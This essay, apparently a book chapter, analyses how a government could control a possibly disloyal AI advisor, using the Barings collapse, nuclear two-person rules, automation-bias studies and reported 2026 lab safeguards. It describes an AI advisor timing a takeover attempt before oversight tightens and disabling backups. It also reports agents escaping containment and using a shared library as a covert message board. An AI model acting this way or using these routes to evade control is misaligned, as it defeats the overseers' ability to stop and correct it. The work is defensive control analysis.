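Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of unauthorized trading by Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. His job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which managers in London considered low-risk. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the unauthorized trades eventually lost £927 million, including the cost of closing them out, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

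Leeson needed money from London to keep the trades open. Hansard (1995) records the British finance minister telling Parliament that London sent it with no independent check on whether the requests were valid. Barings put no limit on this funding, which reached twice the group's capital just before the collapse. A cap of a quarter of capital would have stopped it at an eighth of that peak. Leeson would probably have had to close his positions much earlier, although some of the options he had sold could in principle lose more than any amount London sent.

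The investigators could not determine Leeson's motives. To set a deterrence cap, the bank would have had to estimate what he stood to gain, which was presumably far less than the £927 million it lost. It could have set a survival cap knowing only its own capital.

Banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on any exposure above 25 percent of their capital, but in 1993 the Bank gave Barings what the inquiry called an "informal concession". The Independent reported that the concession removed any limit on how much of its capital Barings could commit to the two exchanges. The Bank took almost two years to reimpose the limit while it considered the policy questions. The inquiry called the delay unacceptable, but could not determine whether it had contributed to the collapse.

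An exemption for the government's advisor could last just as long. If a cyberattack threatens the grid, the ministers might suspend the cap so that the advisor can respond quickly, and perhaps nobody will feel responsible for restoring it afterwards. The advisor may also be the one reporting the attack. The ministers can reduce this danger by deciding in advance who may suspend the cap, on whose evidence and for how many days. The old cap should return automatically unless someone other than the advisor argues for an extension. Even a short exemption should not include powers that let the advisor prevent the cap's return.

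Caps can also fail without any exemption, because nobody adds up the permissions. If ten ministries each let the advisor control 2.4 per period, each respects the cap, but together they expose 24 per period and 240 before detection, which is ten times the deterrence cap and more than the government can survive. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than their sum suggests. One ministry might let the advisor schedule maintenance on the grid, another let it choose the contractors, and a third let it read the security reports. An advisor with all three permissions could send its own people in when nobody was watching.

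Someone therefore has to keep a single tally for the whole government, and it should not be the advisor. At Barings, Leeson ran the back office that processed his own trades, so he could falsify the figures that London relied on. The bank's internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up this role, but Barings did not act.

Raising a cap as a reward for good conduct is harder to resist, because it feels fair. If the ministers raise the advisor's cap of 2.4 per period by 10% after each good period, it passes 24 after 25 periods, even though the forfeit, the detection time and the loss the government can survive have not changed. As a test of loyalty, each increase exposes only disloyal advisors who are too impatient to wait for a higher cap.

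An advisor's good results may be part of the betrayal. Leeson hid his losses from Barings in a secret account, and the bank's managers believed at one point that his supposedly safe trades brought in more than 60 percent of the revenue from its worldwide derivatives business. They did not question these profits, though the inquiry later said they should have regarded them as abnormal.

The ministers can raise the cap when one of the numbers used to set it changes. If new audits find diversions within five periods instead of ten, the deterrence cap can double to 4.8 per period. If engineers install manual controls that keep the grid running whatever the software does, a bad software contract may become a loss the government can survive. A year of excellent recommendations may justify asking the advisor about more subjects, but it does not increase the size of the loss the government can survive.

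## Requiring independent approval, delay and the means to reverse

The stakes of some decisions cannot be reduced. The country has one national grid, and whoever writes its control software can damage all of it, so halving the price of the contract would not halve the danger. The survival cap for such a decision is zero, so the ministers need more than the advisor's recommendation before they act. They can divide the work, add a second approver, impose a delay, proceed in stages or keep the means to reverse the decision. These arrangements lower a betrayal's chance of success, p, or raise its chance of punishment, q. Some also stop the betrayal from being decisive.

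### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means nobody controls a transaction from start to finish. In a finance department, one employee might choose the supplier, a second confirm that the goods arrived and a third make the payment. This mainly raises q, because an employee with no part in a fraud is likely to notice a payment for goods that never came. It also lowers p, since the thief needs an accomplice or convincing forgeries.

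Nick Leeson settled his own trades at Barings. In early 1995, the bank's outside auditors asked about some £50 million missing from the accounts. Leeson said that a New York trading firm owed the money, and he produced forged confirmations that he had faxed from his own home. The auditors relied on this evidence from Leeson, although a call to the firm would have exposed him, and the bank collapsed within weeks.

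An advisor that recommends the grid's supplier should therefore not also write the acceptance tests, run them or keep the results. This separation is easy to lose with an AI advisor. A system that compares the bids can also draft the contract, test the software and summarize the tests, all in an afternoon, so giving those jobs to anyone else seems wasteful.

Separation of duties helps against a decisive defection only if the other people complete their checks or approvals before the act. If the defection takes down the state's power grid, a bookkeeper who discovers this a month later may have nobody left to report it to.

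### Two-person rules

American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. The two officers in a Minuteman missile crew must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, a second crew in another underground control center must also send the command. An officer who wanted to start a war would need several accomplices, which greatly lowers p, and approaching each one would risk exposure, which raises q.

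These rules protect against a launch that nobody ordered. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Similarly, having two officials confirm the minister's signature on the grid contract would stop a forgery, but not a bad contract that the minister signed because the advisor vouched for it.

Suppose instead that a second approver examines the recommendation itself. The advisor and the approver each have a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. A loyal approver always recognizes a bad recommendation, and a disloyal approver always works with a disloyal advisor. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

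Suppose that half the time, a single cause, such as a foreign intelligence service that recruits from their old department, determines the loyalty of both approvers. The chance that both are disloyal is 5 percent in those cases and still 0.25 percent in the others. The average is about 2.6 percent, more than ten times the figure for independent approvers.

| People or systems that must agree, including the advisor | Independent | One shared cause half the time | Always one shared cause |
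|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10 | practically zero | 2.5% | 5% |

If half the cases have a shared cause, adding approvers cannot bring the risk below 2.5 percent. Reducing the shared cases to a tenth would lower the risk to 0.7 percent with only two approvers. The ministers should therefore try to find one approver who has little in common with the advisor, rather than collect more signatures.

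If a betrayal would do damage worth 10,000, an independent second approver cuts the expected loss from 500 to 25, and a partly dependent one cuts it to about 263. For an office furniture contract, where the most the government could lose is 5, a second approver saves less than 0.25, which probably doesn't justify the time the review takes.

Loyal approvers also miss some bad recommendations. If a loyal approver recognizes nine out of ten, a disloyal advisor gets past with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5 percent. That is well above the 2.9 percent at which a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile in the running example. With two such approvers, who work independently of each other and of the advisor, the chance falls to 2.1 percent, and the present bond and salary deter an advisor that values them. This assumes that the government can punish every failed attempt, which is optimistic.

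Loyal approvers sometimes reject good proposals. If each wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, two approvers block 19 percent and five block 41 percent.

### Approvers that share a flaw or a source

An approver built on the same model as the advisor belongs in the table's last column. It may catch a random error, but it has the same aims as the advisor, and telling it to be a skeptical reviewer doesn't change those aims. A model from another developer is closer to the middle column.

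Copies might also coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their containment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that agents meant to be isolated from one another wrote files to an internal software library and used it as a message board. They were not approving each other's work, so the case is little evidence of how often approvers would collude, but it does show that separate accounts are not enough to isolate agents that can all write to the same service.

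Loyal approvers can also fail together if they rely on the same information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Several people had to approve any transfer from the wallet, and they approved this transaction because the thieves had tampered with the web page where they viewed it. The page showed a routine transfer, but the data they signed handed over control of the wallet. More approvers looking at the same page would not have helped, but one person who decoded the transaction on a separate device could have stopped it.

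An advisor that prepares the ministers' briefing is in the same position as that web page. If two ministries each read its comparison of the four suppliers and agree that the second is safest, they have at most checked its arithmetic. An independent approver would need to get the bids directly from the suppliers, choose its own engineers to inspect the software, and write down its conclusion before seeing the advisor's. Someone other than the advisor has to choose the approver.

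An official and an AI model make a reasonable pair of approvers, because a flaw in the model's training does not affect the official and a bribe would probably not work on the model. They stop being independent if all of the official's information comes from the model.

### When rulers create rival forces

Rulers who fear their own army often set up a presidential guard or a militarized police to oppose it, a strategy known as counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) tested this strategy with data on countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival forces, mainly because some soldiers then had an incentive to resist the coup. The added difficulty of coordinating across forces mattered less.

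A second approver also needs its own reason to object. A regulator that gets its budget from parliament and would have to answer for a blackout has such a reason, but an assistant hired by the advisor does not.

The strategy has drawbacks. De Bruin did not find fewer coup attempts where rulers had rival forces, and the odds of an attempt were higher in the year after a new force was created. Some of that increase may reflect rulers who created the force because they already expected trouble. But resentment in the regular army, which De Bruin (2020) identifies in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, is also a plausible direct cause. New Books Network's introduction to an interview about the book, *Erica De Bruin, "How to Prevent Coups D'État"*, adds that counterbalancing may affect the likelihood of civil war. So counterbalancing lowers p without necessarily deterring anyone, and a failed attempt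 can still be very destructive.

Even if a disloyal AI advisor feels no resentment, it can recognize that its chance to take over is about to shrink. Suppose an attempt has a 30 percent chance of success today, but only a 2 percent chance once a second approver starts work in January. In the running example, an attempt in December improves the advisor's position by 279 on average, while one in January would make it worse off. The ministers should therefore restrict the advisor's access before announcing the new approver.

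### Whether a person would refuse

Most proposals for controlling AI advice rely on a human approver, but experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

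| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong, although they could see the images themselves. A minister who sees only a summary has less to go on. But the experiment took place outside normal clinical work, and doctors might be more careful with a real patient.

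Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. These results alone don't justify removing the human approver as advisors improve, because the experiments measured average performance. The ministers might accept slightly worse decisions in return for protection against one disastrous betrayal, though they would get that protection only if the approver could recognize the betrayal.

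Approvers do better when they have to think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice in several ways. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. Participants also tended to dislike the methods that worked best, so an office that lets its staff choose the method will probably end up with a less protective one.

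An approver also needs enough time. A minister with three hours to review sixty recommendations has three minutes for each. The minister would do better to spend half an hour on each of the five most dangerous and rely on caps and audits for the rest.

An approver also needs an independent source of information and the freedom to refuse. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He had independent reasons to doubt the warning, since ground radar showed nothing and he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His superiors later reprimanded him over his paperwork. An official who expects a reprimand for delaying a contract will find it easier to sign, especially if only refusals need a written justification.

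The ministers can measure how good their approvers are by mixing deliberately bad recommendations into the ordinary ones and stopping the bad ones before they take effect. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If an approver catches 12 out of 20, a disloyal advisor's chance of getting past the approver is about 43 percent, counting the 5 percent chance that the approver is disloyal too. A real betrayal would probably be subtler than the planted ones, so the actual chance is likely higher.

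Current international commitments barely address such conditions. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said in a briefing published by the White House that the two countries had never made this statement before. Two months earlier, a summit of nearly 100 countries in Seoul had adopted a similar, non-binding declaration, which China did not sign (Fortune, 2024).

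A president who orders a nuclear strike because of an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still satisfies the wording of the 2024 statement, though the president's authority may be only formal. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a widespread concern that AI in nuclear operations could lead to miscalculation through the loss of "effective" human control, a stricter standard than the statement's. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two countries reaffirm the commitment and discuss how to handle AI errors. As of May 2026, CNAS (2026), an American defense think tank, knew of no follow-up talks on AI since the two presidents met in October 2025.

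### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives approvers time to change their minds and other people time to find what the approvers missed. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so the voters can replace the people who proposed it.

Suppose the advisor has a 90 percent chance of getting faulty grid software installed if the ministers act at once. Instead, they publish the contract, give outside engineers the code and wait. If the engineers have a 5 percent chance each day of finding the fault, the advisor's chance falls to about 19 percent after 30 days and below the break-even 2.9 percent after 67 days.

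If nobody examines the code during the delay, the advisor's chance stays at 90 percent. Delay also does little against faults that inspection cannot reveal. If half of all possible faults are of that kind, the chance stays above 45 percent however long the ministers wait.

Delay therefore lowers p to the extent that people use the time. It also raises q a little, because the engineers' findings are evidence. The act is still just as decisive once the period ends, and the government goes without the new software for two months. If the software would save 3 units a month, the government loses 6. That is a small loss compared with the 10,000 it could lose from the decision, but the same wait on every purchase would bring the ministry to a standstill.

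### Stages with a stopping point

The ministers could also install the software in one region, inspect the results and only then decide whether to install it in the next. Each inspection is another chance to discover a betrayal, which lowers p. While most of the grid still runs on the old software, the government can survive losing the part that runs on the new software, so a betrayal at that stage is not decisive.

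A patient advisor can defeat a region-by-region rollout with a software fault that stays dormant until the last region is connected. The ministers can respond by never connecting that region. If a different supplier permanently runs 30 percent of the grid, enough for the hospitals, the water supply and the army, then no fault in the first supplier's software is decisive. This arrangement requires two sets of engineers and probably means higher prices.

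AI developers have begun to divide their work into stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, internal use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model, it operates outside the research sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. This may give a disloyal model a better opportunity to defect than public release would, so the review before internal use matters at least as much as the review before public release.

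A stopping point is of little use if everybody expects to continue. OpenAI's safety policy promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches its highest risk level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The promise is voluntary, and after the July incident, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The company has stopped work at other times, pausing one form of training on its newest model for two weeks in August and suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

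Stopping is expensive for a company whose competitors carry on. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for common thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards, but does not specify the first threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of a certain kind, which would make stopping the default. The ministers could apply the same rule to the grid, keeping the second region on the old software unless somebody other than the advisor signs a report on the first region.

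### Keeping a way back

If the old control system is still in place and engineers still know how to run it, the ministers can switch back after a betrayal. The betrayal is then no longer decisive, and the courts and police can still punish it, so the bond and the salary matter again. This deters betrayal more than any other arrangement in this section, but only if the backup works.

Suppose the advisor has a 90 percent chance of getting control of the grid. If an untested backup works 70 percent of the time, the advisor has a 27 percent chance (0.9 × 0.3) of keeping control. If monthly drills raise the backup's reliability to 98 percent, that chance falls to 1.8 percent, which is below the break-even point. The drills have to include switching to the backup without the advisor's help, because an advisor that controls the backup, or the phone system the engineers would use to coordinate, can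 block the switch at the same time as it takes the grid.

Some acts cannot be reversed, such as stealing a secret, launching a missile or moving money through five foreign accounts. For those, the government has to rely on approval and delay beforehand.

Stopping an AI advisor is easier than undoing what it has done. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring software sends the system the number of a suspicious job. The next time that job sends a request to the model, the computers running the model find that the job no longer has permission and refuse. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control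 Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with, the computers refuse every request it covers.

This limit is structural because the refusal does not depend on the model's cooperation. It applies only on computers that check with Control Room, so it would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. A government that relies on a developer's switch also has to persuade the developer to use it, so the ministers need their own switch to cut the advisor off from the grid.

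People also need time to decide, which the 35 seconds do not include. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. Thirty-five seconds is less than half a percent of that time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and people can investigate afterwards. It is also safer for a government to cut access first and investigate second, provided access is easy to restore.

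Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is a 37-page document meant to keep people in control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, the models must not resist correction or shutdown, must not expand their goals on their own, and must make any AI system they delegate work to obey shutdown orders as well (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 for six weeks of consultation and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

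The rule about delegated work matters because stopping an advisor achieves little if ten assistants keep following its instructions. But the code only describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave. If training succeeds, the models will accept shutdown. If it fails, the code won't constrain a disloyal model, though a switch that works even if the model resists would still stop it.

These safeguards use resources that could go into better advice. Monitoring during development adds about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A government would also pay for its second engineers, its drills and keeping an old control room in reserve.

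### When delay is dangerous

Delay can cause a disaster. During a cyberattack on the grid, a rule that requires two approvals and a day's wait might give the attacker time to finish. A disloyal approver could also help the attacker by refusing. If each approver independently has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, requiring two approvers instead of one raises the chance that a disloyal person can block the response from 5 percent to 9.75 percent.

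Suppose the attack does 20 units of damage an hour to the government, and the advisor proposes a response that would give it control of the whole network. If there is a 5 percent chance that the advisor is disloyal and would use that control to do 10,000 units of damage, acting at once has an expected loss of 500 units from disloyalty. A check that is certain to expose a bad proposal is worthwhile if it takes less than 25 hours. If it would expose only half of bad proposals, the limit is 12.5 hours. If the attack does 1,000 units of damage an hour, even a perfect check has to be finished within 30 minutes.

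Delay is hardest to build into nuclear forces, since a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour and a president may have only minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to find out whether the warning was real. The article also proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation.

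The grid needs the same kind of preparation. If local operators can keep each region running by hand for a week, an attack does less damage per hour and the ministers have more time to check the advisor's proposal. They can also approve some emergency actions in advance, such as isolating a damaged substation for up to six hours, and let any one authorized person or system take them. One person should also be able to disconnect the advisor, but giving it new powers should require two people with separate sources of information, even during an attack.
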